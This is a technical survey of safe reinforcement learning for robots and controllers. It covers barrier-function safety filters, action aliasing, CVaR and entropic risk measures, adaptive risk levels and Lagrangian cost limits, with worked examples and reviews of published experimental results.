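The simplest choice is to train the policy without a filter and add one at deployment. The training data then contain the policy's own actions and their consequences, including crashes, so the filter cannot bias the updates. This requires a simulator, where crashes do no damage. Once the filter is on, however, the machine may encounter situations that never arose in training, such as sliding along a wall until it stalls.

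A designer can also run the filter during training. If the filter is valid, the machine stays safe while it learns, but every recorded outcome results from the filter's output, which may differ from the action the policy proposed, and the policy may become dependent on the corrections. The third choice is to train the policy to satisfy the barrier condition, either by penalising proposals that violate it or by making the filter's calculation part of the policy, after which some designers remove the filter.

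If the filter keeps the machine away from the boundary during training, the learner also gathers the least data near the boundary, where a model error does the most harm.

### The first combined system

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combined a barrier filter with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. Both are *policy-gradient* methods, which estimate how the expected reward changes with each policy parameter and then adjust the parameters slightly to increase it. A Gaussian process learned the error of a rough initial model from each batch of runs, so the filter's margin could shrink during training.

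Suppose the policy proposes a three-metre move and the filter shortens it to one metre. An ordinary update tests small changes to the proposal, such as 2.9 or 3.1 metres, but the filter shortens all of these to one metre too. Cheng and colleagues therefore add past corrections to the policy, so that the next update starts from the one-metre move. Because storing every earlier policy would be impractical, they train a second neural network to predict the sum of the corrections. The filter still checks the final action, so errors in this network do not affect safety.

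The tests used two simulated tasks. In one, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the filter's initial model overstated both its mass and its length by 40%. The pendulum never left the safe range during training with the filter, while the same learners without it violated the limit severely and found good controllers less reliably. In the other task, the fourth car in a line of five had to save fuel while keeping at least 2 metres from its neighbours. There were no violations with the filter, but almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never learned a good driving policy, with or without the filter, but the filter still kept the car safe.

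The pendulum results partly contradict the concern that the filter causes a shortage of data from the edge of the safe range. Under the first policy, the pendulum moved to that edge and stayed there, because a filter that makes the smallest possible correction leaves a bad policy at the boundary. Early training therefore produced plenty of boundary data, though only for the actions the filter allowed. By the end, the pendulum quickly returned to upright and the filter was inactive. Cheng and colleagues fitted the Gaussian process to only the latest 1,000 or so data points, so the boundary data would have dropped out as the policy improved. Here, the shortage would come more from successful learning than from the filter.

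The safety theorem has a gap. It treats a margin that covers the model error at a single state as if it covered the whole run. Cheng and colleagues also assume that the designer already has a valid safe set and that the model's error depends only on the state. The second assumption fails even for their pendulum. The wrong mass and length make the model underestimate the effect of the motor's torque by a factor of 2.7, so the error depends on the torque, and a correction that ignores the action cannot represent it.

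### When different actions have the same result

A safety filter can correct different proposed actions to the same action, a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls *action aliasing*. If the filter lets the robot move at most one metre, proposals of 1.5 and 3 metres both become one metre and earn the same reward, so the learner cannot tell that 1.5 metres was closer to being acceptable.

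The safety filter's effect on training depends on where the algorithm places it. Most algorithms for continuous actions train two networks: an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which predicts the long-run reward of each action. Training shifts the actor towards actions with higher predicted reward.

Existing algorithms work unchanged if they treat the filter as part of the environment. The critic then estimates the value of the action the policy proposed. The true value is the same for every proposal above one metre, so its gradient there is zero and gives the actor no direction. In practice, the critic's approximation smooths the kink at one metre, which may leave the actor a little guidance.

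If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm differentiates through the correction. For example, if the filter caps moves at one metre, the derivative of the executed move with respect to the proposed move is zero for proposals above one metre. With several action dimensions, the learner still receives a gradient along the edge of the permitted set but none perpendicular to it, so the gradient doesn't push the policy towards proposals that need less correction.

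Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same whether the safety filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment, so the choice affects only how well training works. In their experiments, aliasing, in which the filter maps different proposed actions to the same safe action, did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. For example, if the filter reduces proposals of 1.5 metres and three metres to one metre, a penalty of one unit per metre gives them penalties of 0.5 and 2, so the learner can tell them apart again. With suitable remedies, making the filter part of the policy matched or outperformed the improved version of the environment-based approach on a range of tasks.

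### Removing the filter after training

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested how well a policy avoids obstacles after the filter is removed. A simulated robot had to reach a goal on a flat map with obstacles. They trained some policies with a filter, some with a safety reward, and some with both. The safety reward penalised each proposed action for how much it violated the barrier condition and how far it was from the corrected action. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot reached the goal.

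| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy from filter-only training did worse than one trained without a filter. During training, it could aim straight through an obstacle without being penalized, because the filter prevented the collision. This is the clearest evidence that filtering can deprive a learner of data it needs. However, the missing data are about the consequences of unsafe actions, and the robot may still have spent plenty of time near obstacles.

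The safety reward made up for almost all of this. When policies were tested with the filter off, training with both the reward and the filter improved the result by only 0.8 percentage points over training with the reward alone, well within the sampling error of 1,000 trials. With random disturbances to the robot's velocity, the difference was 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up learning.

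Keeping the filter after training also lowered the failure rate of the policy trained with both, from 7.3% to 1.0%. Yang and colleagues did not add a filter to a policy trained without one, so their results don't show whether filtering during training is better than adding the filter only at deployment.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless ran the Unitree G1 humanoid robot without a filter, because noisy state estimates and limited computing power make one hard to run on such a machine. Without the filter, the barrier guarantee no longer applies. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to move into them. It also climbed 30-centimetre steps, where it caught its foot and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier terms. They report no success rates for these tests.

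A policy that learns to keep back from the boundary can also help when the filter's model is wrong. The robot on the sloping floor left the safe set only because its policy kept driving it forward. A policy that stopped a metre short on its own would leave a margin for the model's error.

### Filters that rely on a learned model

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, let the model's learned error term depend on the action as well as the state. The term varies only linearly with the action, so the filter remains a quadratic program. To encourage exploration, the planner uses a model drawn at random from those that fit the data, while the filter uses the best estimate.

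Each version had 100 training runs on a simulated cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole) and a simulated quadrotor. A run counted as safe only if h stayed positive in every training episode. When the filter used the learned model without a margin for error, only 19% of cart-pole runs and none of the quadrotor runs were safe. The violations were small. The average minimum h for the cart-pole was −0.013, which for a stationary cart means 1.6 centimetres past a 2.5-metre limit. With a margin for the model's error, all of the cart-pole runs and 98% of the quadrotor runs were safe.

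The margin comes from *adaptive conformal prediction*, which takes a high quantile of the model's past errors and raises it when a new error exceeds it. Zhou and colleagues set the allowed failure probability at 2% and note that their results stay within it. But the 2% limit applies to the barrier condition at a single step, while the results are failure rates over whole runs, so the comparison doesn't test the theorem.

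At any given moment, this margin is the same size everywhere, whereas a Gaussian process would widen it where data are scarce. The uniform size may have mattered little here because the task took the quadrotor close to the boundary, with the goal at a height of 3.0 metres and the limit at 3.2 metres. If a task rarely took the machine near the boundary, the margin would mostly reflect errors made elsewhere. The failures without a margin show that model errors at the boundary matter, but Zhou and colleagues do not compare them with errors elsewhere, so the boundary errors may not come from a lack of data.

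In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) instead train the model before the policy starts learning, on a million recorded transitions that they assume cover the relevant states. The model then doesn't depend on what the filtered policy explores, but on a real machine someone would first have to collect the data near the boundary. The model is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that each predict the next state and the size of the random noise around it.

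The filter then corrects a TRPO policy during another million steps of training. In tests on three simulated walking or running robots with speed limits, CAPSULE had fewer violations than three cost-limit methods and earned comparable rewards. On Half-Cheetah, every method still had many violations. The cost-limit methods had neither the filter nor the recorded data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the uncertainty margin contributed.

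That margin also ignores how much the networks' predictions differ, which is the main sign that data are scarce. It uses only the average of their noise estimates. Suppose one network predicts h(next) = 0.2 and another predicts 1.0, each with a noise estimate of 0.05. The filter uses the average prediction of 0.6 and a margin based on 0.05, even though the networks may disagree because they had little data for such states.

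The policy updates are also biased because Narava and colleagues store the corrected action for training, while TRPO's formula assumes that each stored action came from the policy. This assumption becomes less accurate as the filter intervenes more often.

### Finding a valid safe set to train in

All these filters need a safe set in which a permitted action always exists. Yun and colleagues obtain one by first training a backup policy, as Lederer and colleagues did. To check a state, the filter simulates the backup policy for a fixed time T. The state belongs to the set if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a small region around a resting point, where a simple controller can provably hold the system. Only that small region needs a separate proof. If the model is correct, a poorly trained backup policy makes the set smaller but not unsafe.

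For the braking car, full braking could serve as the backup policy and standstill as the final region. With braking of 6 m/s² and T = 2 seconds, the set contains only speeds up to 12 m/s, since a faster car could not stop in that time. To include 20 m/s, T must be at least 3.3 seconds. A longer simulation makes the set larger but gives the filter more constraints to check, so Yun and colleagues train the backup policy to reach the final region as quickly as possible.

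The method then trains the task policy with the filter as its last layer. Here too, the filter always permits the backup policy's action. The method was safe in all tests on a simulated lane-keeping vehicle and a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state, and it outperformed every baseline.

The larger set gives the learner more room to explore, but the filter must stay in place after training because the guarantee applies only to the corrected actions. The guarantee also depends on the backup path being simulated accurately. For example, a simulation that assumes a dry road would show the car stopping in time when, on a wet road, it would not.

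### Handing over control gradually

In *AutoSafe*, the method that Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, the controller blends two actions:

executed action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action

The safe action comes from a controller that the designer certified in advance using a model. The weight λ is zero well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at the boundary. A learned parameter p, between 1 and 25, determines how close to the boundary the rise happens. With a tenth of the full safety margin left, λ is 0.85 if p = 1 and 0.08 if p = 25.

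Blending the policy's action with the safe controller's avoids the sudden loss of the learning signal when a filter replaces the whole action. Cao and colleagues showed this on a cart-pole whose safe controller steered towards a position 10 or 20 centimetres from the one the task required. With abrupt switching, interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps and the critic's errors grew rapidly. With blending, the policy kept improving and relied less on the safe controller over time.

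They also compared methods on four simulated tasks. Each cell gives the average return (total reward) and average number of violations over five training runs.

| Method | Cart-pole | Blood glucose control | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 478.6 / 74.4 | −155.0 / 24.4 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 601.5 / 1,896 |
| Abrupt switch to the safe controller | 384.5 / 0 | −124.0 / 0 | 17.5 / 50 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 |
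| Barrier filter | 448.2 / 43.8 | −143.4 / 13.4 | 132.4 / 877 | 12.9 / 17,502 |
| Blend with the weight trained only for reward | 473.7 / 39.8 | −384.1 / 0 | 88.8 / 47,150 | 477.4 / 961 |
| AutoSafe | 477.7 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 | 740.8 / 0 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

AutoSafe did far better than abrupt switching on the quadrotor but slightly worse on glucose control. On the four-legged robot, the difference in their returns was small compared with the variation between runs.

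The barrier filter's poor results are weak evidence about barrier filters in general. On the four-legged robot, it had nine times as many violations as no filter. Cao and colleagues used the raw state limits as barrier functions, including limits on position or height, for machines whose inputs are forces or accelerations. The input does not appear in the first derivative of a position or height barrier, as with the car whose barrier left out speed. They report that their quadratic program often had no solution near the boundary and that more tuning might have helped.

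Training the weight on the safe action only for reward is dangerous. In the blend trained this way, violations rose sharply as the weight fell, and learning made little further progress. AutoSafe also trains its weight, λ, for reward by adjusting p, but its formula forces λ to 1 at the boundary for any p.

AutoSafe explores even less near the boundary than an ordinary filter does, because the random variation in its actions is multiplied by 1 − λ, which falls to zero at the boundary, where the learned action has no effect. It still had no violations in these simulations. The lack of boundary data did no visible harm because the safe controller and the boundary came from a model that the designer had built before training. If that model is wrong, though, AutoSafe will collect little of the data that could correct it.

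## Choosing a risk measure and its level

The training methods in the last section aim for a high average reward and rely on a filter, a penalty or a safe controller to prevent disasters. A risk-sensitive objective trains the policy itself to give more weight to bad outcomes. The designer usually sets this weight once, before training.

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route A always costs 10. Route B costs 5 on a normal trip and 60 if the robot crashes, and the agent believes that 1% of trips end in a crash. B then costs 5.55 on average. At a risk level of α = 0.25, the worst quarter of trips consists of the 1% with a crash and another 24% without one, so

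CVaR(B) = (0.01 × 60 + 0.24 × 5) / 0.25 = 7.2

This is less than 10, and the agent takes B.

### What a risk level protects against

CVaR ignores the cheapest 75% of trips here and rescales the rest, which multiplies the probability of a crash by 1/0.25 = 4. In general, CVaR is the highest average cost that can result from changing the probabilities if none may grow by more than a factor of 1/α:

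CVaR(Z) = max over q of Σ qᵢzᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and Σ qᵢ = 1

Here pᵢ is the believed probability of the cost zᵢ. The maximum comes from putting as much probability as the limit allows on the highest cost, then on the next highest, until the total reaches 1. For route B, this raises the crash probability from 1% to 4%, and the expected cost is again 0.04 × 60 + 0.96 × 5 = 7.2.

Therefore, 7.2 is an upper limit on B's average cost for any true crash rate up to 4%, but the limit no longer applies above that rate. If 15% of trips end in a crash, B's average cost is 13.25, about a third more than A's, and the agent still chooses B.

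| Risk level α | CVaR of route B | Highest crash rate covered | Route the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.55 | 1% | B |
| 0.25 | 7.2 | 4% | B |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 10% | A |
| 0.05 | 16 | 20% | A |

B has the lower average cost as long as fewer than 9.1% of trips end in a crash. If the belief of 1% is correct, an agent with α = 0.05 incurs a cost of 10 per trip when it could have averaged 5.55. A designer who believes the crash probability is 1% but fears it is 15% can set α to 1/15, or about 0.067. Like setting a margin, this requires a guess about how wrong the model might be. The protection is also proportional to the believed probability. Setting α = 0.25 covers a hazard with a believed probability of 5% up to 20%, but one with a believed probability of 0.1% only up to 0.4%, so the rarest hazards get the least protection.

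The reweighting changes probabilities but not costs, so no α protects against a wrong cost estimate. If the crash really costs 600 instead of 60, B costs 10.95 on average even at the assumed crash rate of 1%. No α helps either if the agent has never seen a crash and gives it a probability of zero, as with the gust that was missing from the wind data.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses a simulated car to demonstrate the second problem. The car can take a short route through a hazardous cell of a grid. It has plenty of data about the other cells but has observed the hazardous one only k times. An agent that applied CVaR to its single best estimate of the probabilities was unsafe only while k was small. The proposed agent instead keeps a *credal set*, which contains all the probability distributions still plausible given the data, and uses the highest CVaR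 in the set. It always avoided the short route, at first because it had too little data about the hazard and later because it had enough to estimate the crash rate.

For the delivery robot, such a set might include every crash rate that the record does not rule out with 95% confidence. After 20 trips on B without a crash, the set includes rates up to 13.9%, so the robot takes A. At α = 0.25, it needs 131 trips without a crash before it accepts B. But a robot that avoids B never makes those trips, so the data must come from somewhere else.

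A designer can also apply α to uncertainty about the model rather than to the outcomes. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) takes the α-quantile of the agent's belief about the expected future value. A small α then penalises actions whose effects the agent knows little about, and a large α encourages the agent to try them. The same α can therefore describe aversion to random outcomes in one paper and aversion to uncertainty about the model in another.

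### Whole-episode risk needs a memory

The choice between whole-episode and step-by-step risk can matter as much as α. Suppose the robot must cross a bridge before it reaches the junction of the two routes. On one day in ten the bridge is jammed, which adds a cost of 30. The believed crash rate on B is still 1%, and the designer wants the lowest whole-episode CVaR at α = 0.1. There are four plans:

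| Route on clear days | Route on jam days | Whole-episode CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40 |
| A | B | 35.55 |
| B | A | 41.8 |
| B | B | 37.8 |

The best plan takes the risky route, B, only after a jam. A jam day is already among the worst tenth of days, so only its average cost matters, and B has the lower average. On a clear day, a crash would add a disastrous day to the worst tenth, so the plan would avoid B even if crashes were much rarer. Because the road ahead is the same in both cases, a policy that carries out this plan must depend on the day's cost so far as well as the robot's position.

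The plan is also not time consistent. If the robot recalculates CVaR at α = 0.1 when it reaches the junction, it gets 10.5 for B and 10 for A, so it takes A even after a jam. Doing so raises the whole-episode CVaR from 35.55 to 40. Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, describe this as a risk level that changes implicitly with the path the agent has observed. In the example, the plan behaves as if α were 1 after a jam and close to 0 on a clear day. Minimizing whole-episode CVaR therefore makes the robot take more risk after bad luck, which a designer may not want.

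### Step-by-step risk compounds caution

Step-by-step risk needs no such memory, because it depends only on the costs still to come. In the bridge example, an agent using it takes A every day and never changes its plan at the junction.

The drawback of applying CVaR at each step is extra caution. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that this compounds the probability assigned to bad outcomes. At α = 0.5, whole-episode CVaR can double the probability of each complete path through the episode, while step-by-step CVaR can double the probability of a bad outcome at every step.

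The difference between step-by-step and whole-episode CVaR grows quickly with episode length. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) shows that step-by-step CVaR can multiply the probability of reaching a state by up to 1/α^(H−1) in an episode of H steps. With α = 0.25 and ten steps, that is a factor of about 262,000, whereas whole-episode CVaR multiplies the probability by at most 4.

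Applying CVaR to the whole episode or to each step can change which route is chosen. Suppose the robot makes 100 independent trips a month, always by the same route, with a crash rate of 1% and α = 0.05. Route A costs 1,000 a month. For route B, the whole-episode CVaR is about 690, because even the worst 5% of months have only three or four crashes. The step-by-step CVaR is 1,600, because it treats each trip as if the crash rate were 20%. Route B is therefore better than A under whole-episode CVaR but worse under step-by-step CVaR, at the same risk level.

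Du and colleagues recommend whole-episode CVaR where a bad outcome means losing more money, as in finance, and step-by-step CVaR where a single catastrophe is unacceptable, as with an unmanned helicopter flying near workers. For the delivery robot, the choice depends on whether 60 is the price of a new bumper or represents an injured pedestrian. The same question applies to a cap on total cost, which the next section covers.

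### Risk measures in distributional learners

*Distributional* reinforcement learning makes these measures convenient to use. Its critic predicts the distribution of each action's future reward, often as a list of quantiles, instead of only the average. The agent can then choose the action with the best CVaR at each state, and changing α takes one line of code.

This common method need not minimise either kind of risk. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, give a counterexample with two decisions. Each time, the agent can accept a sure loss of 5 or a gamble that wins 100 with a probability of 90% and loses 10 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the second gamble on its own has a CVaR of −10, so the agent prefers the sure loss. Given that choice, the first gamble looks worse than a sure loss too, and the agent loses 10 for certain. Had it gambled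 twice, the average of its worst 10% of outcomes would have been a *gain* of 79, because losing both gambles has a probability of only 1%. (The published table gives 7.9, which omits the division by α.)

The method doesn't reliably optimise step-by-step CVaR either, although that measure would also choose the two sure losses. Suppose the agent can either take the two steps from the first section, each with a 10% chance of costing 1, or accept a sure cost of 1.5. The distributional learner uses the distribution of the total cost, which has a CVaR of 1.1, so it chooses the two risky steps. Their step-by-step CVaR is 2, which favours the sure cost.

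Zhou, Liu and colleagues correct the method by making the critic's predictions depend on the entire history of the episode, and prove that the corrected version converges to the best policy for whole-episode risk. Moghimi and Ku's method needs less memory because it adds only two numbers to the state, the discounted reward collected so far and the current discount. For CVaR, *Beyond CVaR* (2025) explains that one number is enough: the gap between the reward so far and the threshold for the worst α of outcomes, rescaled for the discount. However, that threshold depends on the policy, so proving optimality requires a search over every possible starting value. *Beyond CVaR* calls the equivalent search for a broader family of risk measures impractical. Moghimi and Ku instead alternate between improving the policy and updating the weights it implies, which may reach only a local optimum.

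*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) avoids the step-by-step update. Its algorithm collects a batch of complete episodes, ranks them by total reward and gives the worst ones more weight in the policy update. In six simulated navigation tasks with obstacles, a moderately pessimistic weighting reduced safety costs and increased reward. The policy's only input is still the current state, so it could not follow the bridge plan unless the designer added the cost so far to that input. The batch size also limits how small α can be. With 30 episodes, a CVaR at α = 0.05 would depend on the worst one or two.

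### The entropic criterion in practice

The entropic criterion avoids the conflict between whole-episode and step-by-step risk, but it reacts strongly to its parameter θ. With a crash rate of 1%, it prices route B as follows:

| θ | Entropic cost of B | Crash rate implied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.7 | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 17.3 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 37.0 | 99.8% |

Halving α from 0.25 to 0.125 raises B's CVaR from 7.2 to 9.4. Doubling θ from 0.05 to 0.1 more than doubles the entropic cost and switches the agent's choice from B to A, with the switch occurring at about θ = 0.068.

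The last column comes from a second reweighting identity. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use it to connect the criterion to model error. In the notation for costs, it is

ρ(Z) = max over Q of { E_Q[Z] − (1/θ) D(Q, P) }

where P is the believed distribution, Q is any other, and D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far Q departs from P. CVaR permits any change up to a fixed factor and none beyond it. The entropic criterion permits every change but charges for it, and a larger θ makes the charge smaller.

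As a result, its protection weakens gradually. For any true distribution Q, the average cost is at most ρ(Z) + D(Q, P)/θ. If the true crash rate is 15% and θ = 0.05, this limit is 7.73 + 5.53 = 13.26, which is just above B's real average of 13.25 but well above the 7.73 on which the agent based its choice. Like CVaR, the criterion cannot protect against a crash that has zero probability under P but not under Q, because the divergence is then infinite.

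Noorani and colleagues trained controllers on a simulated cart-pole with a pole length of 0.5 and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. An ordinary controller performed much worse when the length changed, and they report that the risk-sensitive controllers were more robust.

Training with this criterion also causes numerical underflow and overflow. The usual algorithm learns the average of exp(−θR), where R is the total reward, because this average obeys a simple recursive equation. If the total reward is 200 and θ = 1, the exponential is e^(−200), which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic most neural networks use. For a risk-seeking agent with θ = −1, it is e^200, which is too large for that format to represent.

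In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) measured the effect on a cart-pole with two cautious and two risk-seeking settings. The usual algorithm learned a good policy in only one of the four. Their alternative trains the network to predict the logarithm of the average. It splits the product of exponentials that remains in the updates into a factor between −1 and 1 and an exponential, which it rescales within each batch and clips. With these changes, the agent learned the best policy in all four settings.

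The next experiment used simulated robots that received large random rewards and penalties in one region of the track. The new algorithm mostly kept its robots out of that region. It earned more reward than an older entropic algorithm on all three robots and about as much as the other cautious methods, with a clear advantage on the most complex robot.

Even a numerically stable method requires a choice of θ. Granados and Pacheco say that θ needs tuning for each task and that their method may not stabilise training everywhere. On a small grid with a cliff, where the algorithm stored every value in a table, moderate caution produced a sensible detour. With ten times as much caution, the value estimates exploded and the agent never reached its goal.

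The practical algorithm also discounts future values, so whole-episode risk no longer equals step-by-step risk. With a constant θ and a discount factor of 0.99, the update's risk aversion is about 2.7 times as high for a risk a hundred steps ahead as for one of the same discounted size now.

### Letting unfamiliarity set the risk level

If no single α suits every condition, the controller could adjust it while running. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt, ARA, and motivates it with a small experiment. An agent had to cross a grid through a gap in a pool of lava while wind sometimes turned it off course. The researchers computed the agent's value function for a light south wind, which turned the agent 25% of the time, and then tested values of α in steps of 0.1 under other winds.

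| Test wind | Failures with the best α | Average over all α | Failures with the worst α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light south (training) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 34% | 44% | 49% |

The best α was 0.5 in the strong south wind. For the north and east winds, the best values were 0.1 and 0.9, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which value goes with which wind. Schubert and colleagues conclude that users cannot easily identify the right α and that it should adapt to the conditions.

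The experiment doesn't show that α had any effect on the failure rate. Each rate comes from 100 episodes, and the best of about ten α values was known only after the tests. If every α had the same true failure rate of 27% in the north wind, chance alone would typically spread ten such results over about 14 percentage points. The observed spread was 11 points. In the east wind, the expected and observed spreads were both about 15 points.

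The change of wind clearly did matter. Even the best α failed in 22% and 34% of episodes under the unfamiliar directions, and these figures are optimistic because that α was picked in hindsight. The reweighting identity suggests an explanation. A stronger south wind makes familiar accidents more frequent, and the agent coped with that fairly well. But a wind from a new direction turns the agent in ways its model gave zero probability, and reweighting can't raise a zero probability, whatever the α.

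ARA sets the risk level by how unfamiliar the current state is:

α = exp(−u)

The novelty u is measured with *random network distillation*. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce its output for the states the agent visits. The second network's error is small for states the agent has visited often and large for new ones. ARA divides this error by its running average, so a state of average novelty gets α = 0.37 and one three times as novel gets α = 0.05.

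Schubert and colleagues argue that novelty indicates danger because an agent learns to avoid failures and so rarely visits the states around them. However, novelty and danger do not always coincide. The robot becomes cautious in a harmless new corridor but not on an icy floor that looks dry, at least until it starts to slide.

ARA was tested on two simulated walking robots, a four-legged Ant and a one-legged Hopper, whose mass and friction changed by up to 20% between episodes. On Ant, ARA's final reward was at least 14% higher than that of a risk-neutral agent or any agent with α fixed at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The agent with α = 0.75 reached only about 60% of ARA's reward. On Hopper, the order of the fixed levels was reversed: α = 0.75 did about as well as ARA and learned as quickly, while α = 0.25 fell behind. These results are better evidence than the windy grid that the best fixed level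 depends on the task.

On a third robot, which had to walk over obstacles, ARA eventually failed a quarter as often as the risk-neutral agent and a seventh as often as agents with a fixed level. The agents with α = 0.5 and 0.75 earned somewhat more reward.

All these results come from five training runs per method, and Schubert and colleagues tested the agents on the same range of conditions in which they trained. They did not test ARA on the windy grid, the problem that motivated it. When Ant's mass and friction stayed constant, some ARA agents became so cautious that they explored too little and learned poorly. ARA also replaces a fixed α with a fixed formula for computing it, and its performance depends on that formula. With α = 1 − u or 1 − u² instead of exp(−u), learning on the changing Ant almost stopped after 200,000 steps.

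### Adaptive risk levels since 2021

Later navigation systems set α from other signals. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lowers α as obstacles get closer and another, ART-IQN, that forecasts α from the lower tail of the predicted rewards. It criticizes both for relying on a rule chosen in advance and on signals that may miss a danger, such as a water current that a boat's sensors cannot detect. It also notes that training usually keeps α constant within an episode, so the policy gets little practice with a level that changes during one.

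Their method represents caution as a set of weights on the quantiles of the predicted reward, rather than as a single α, and varies these weights at random during training. At deployment, it evaluates each action under the worst weights in a permitted set. They report fewer collisions and more completed tasks in simulations with several vehicles.

The designer still has to choose the size of the permitted set of weightings. If the set contained every weighting that gives no quantile more than 1/α times its equal share, the worst case would be CVaR at level α. The agent also practices with varied caution only briefly, because the random variation in the weights shrinks faster than one over the number of training steps. After a thousand steps, the variation is less than a thousandth of its initial size, so unless it starts out very large, the agent does most of its training with almost equal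 weights.

*Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis of a learner whose risk level α changes over time. It measures the total change in α and compares the learner's losses with those of the best action at each moment. It takes the sequence of levels as given and does not address how to choose them.

All the distributional methods, fixed or adaptive, assume that the learned distribution describes real risks. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested this assumption on 33 agents trained with three standard algorithms on simplified Atari games. He looked for states where an agent's predictions implied that its two best actions differed in risk as well as in average reward. He then restarted the game from such states 2,000 times for each action and compared the real outcomes with the predictions.

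Depending on the game and algorithm, real outcomes contradicted 40 to 95% of the strongest predicted differences and confirmed almost none. For the algorithm studied most closely, the correlation between predicted and real differences was about zero. Choosing actions by the learned CVaR in those states sometimes helped and sometimes did significantly worse than choosing at random. Combining several networks, training with a risk-sensitive objective and recalibrating the predictions all failed to solve the problem.

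This is a single-author preprint, and its games seem to contain few real trade-offs between risk and reward. In a control experiment with deliberate gambles of known size, the same test confirmed every real difference in the states checked, and CVaR chose the safer action at least 99% of the time. The learned distributions can evidently represent risk that is frequent and visible in training. Where the real differences are small, lowering α may only amplify the network's errors.

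## Setting a cost limit and carrying it to new conditions

A cost limit caps something a designer can count, such as the seconds a robot spends too close to a worker. This makes it easier to choose than a risk level such as α or θ, which sets how much weight bad outcomes get. A policy can still exceed the limit, either because training didn't bring costs below it or because costs rose under new conditions.

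### How training enforces the limit

Suppose the warehouse robot can drive through a busy loading bay or go around it. If it drives through, it always spends 40 seconds near workers and earns a reward of 10. If it takes the detour, it always spends 10 seconds near workers and earns 6. The cost is the number of seconds spent near workers, and the cost limit d is 25.

The most common method charges the policy for its cost at a price λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*. The policy maximises

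E[reward] − λ (E[cost] − d)

and after each batch of episodes the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (average cost − d))

Here η is a step size. λ rises while the robot's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The robot takes the detour once λ is above 0.133. With η = 0.001 and λ starting at zero, it exceeds the limit by driving through the bay for nine batches before it switches. Then λ falls, the robot returns to the bay, and the two routes continue to alternate. The average cost over many batches approaches 25, but the final policy has a cost of either 40 or 10.

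Neural-network policies change more gradually, but their multipliers can oscillate too. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) mention a variant that uses a controller from control engineering to damp the oscillation. They also note that simple multiplier methods matched or beat more sophisticated ones in earlier benchmarks.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses *trust-region* steps instead. Each update may change the policy only slightly, because data from the current policy are a poor guide to how a very different one would perform. Within that region, CPO takes the step with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost stays within the limit. If the limit is 25, the expected cost is now 22, and a full step would raise it by 6, CPO takes half a step. But the prediction comes from a limited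 sample. If its errors are equally likely in either direction, a step whose predicted cost is exactly at the limit will actually exceed it half the time.

In the doctoral thesis *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Feng (2025) attributes many constraint violations to seeking the highest reward at every update. Feng's algorithm estimates the risk that an update will break the constraint and becomes more cautious when that risk is high. Feng reports that, in the best case, the algorithm had 99% fewer violations than existing methods while performing comparably.

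### Cost estimates that are too low or too high

The cost predictions often come from a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the future cost of each action. If it underestimates the cost of a rarely visited hazard, the policy moves toward that hazard. *Conservative* critics therefore raise their estimates, but this can also shrink the differences between them. Suppose two actions have true costs of 2 and 8. If the critic predicts 12 and 18, the policy can still learn which action is safer. But if the predictions are 18 and 18.5, they barely distinguish the two actions, and with a high multiplier the policy may stop improving.

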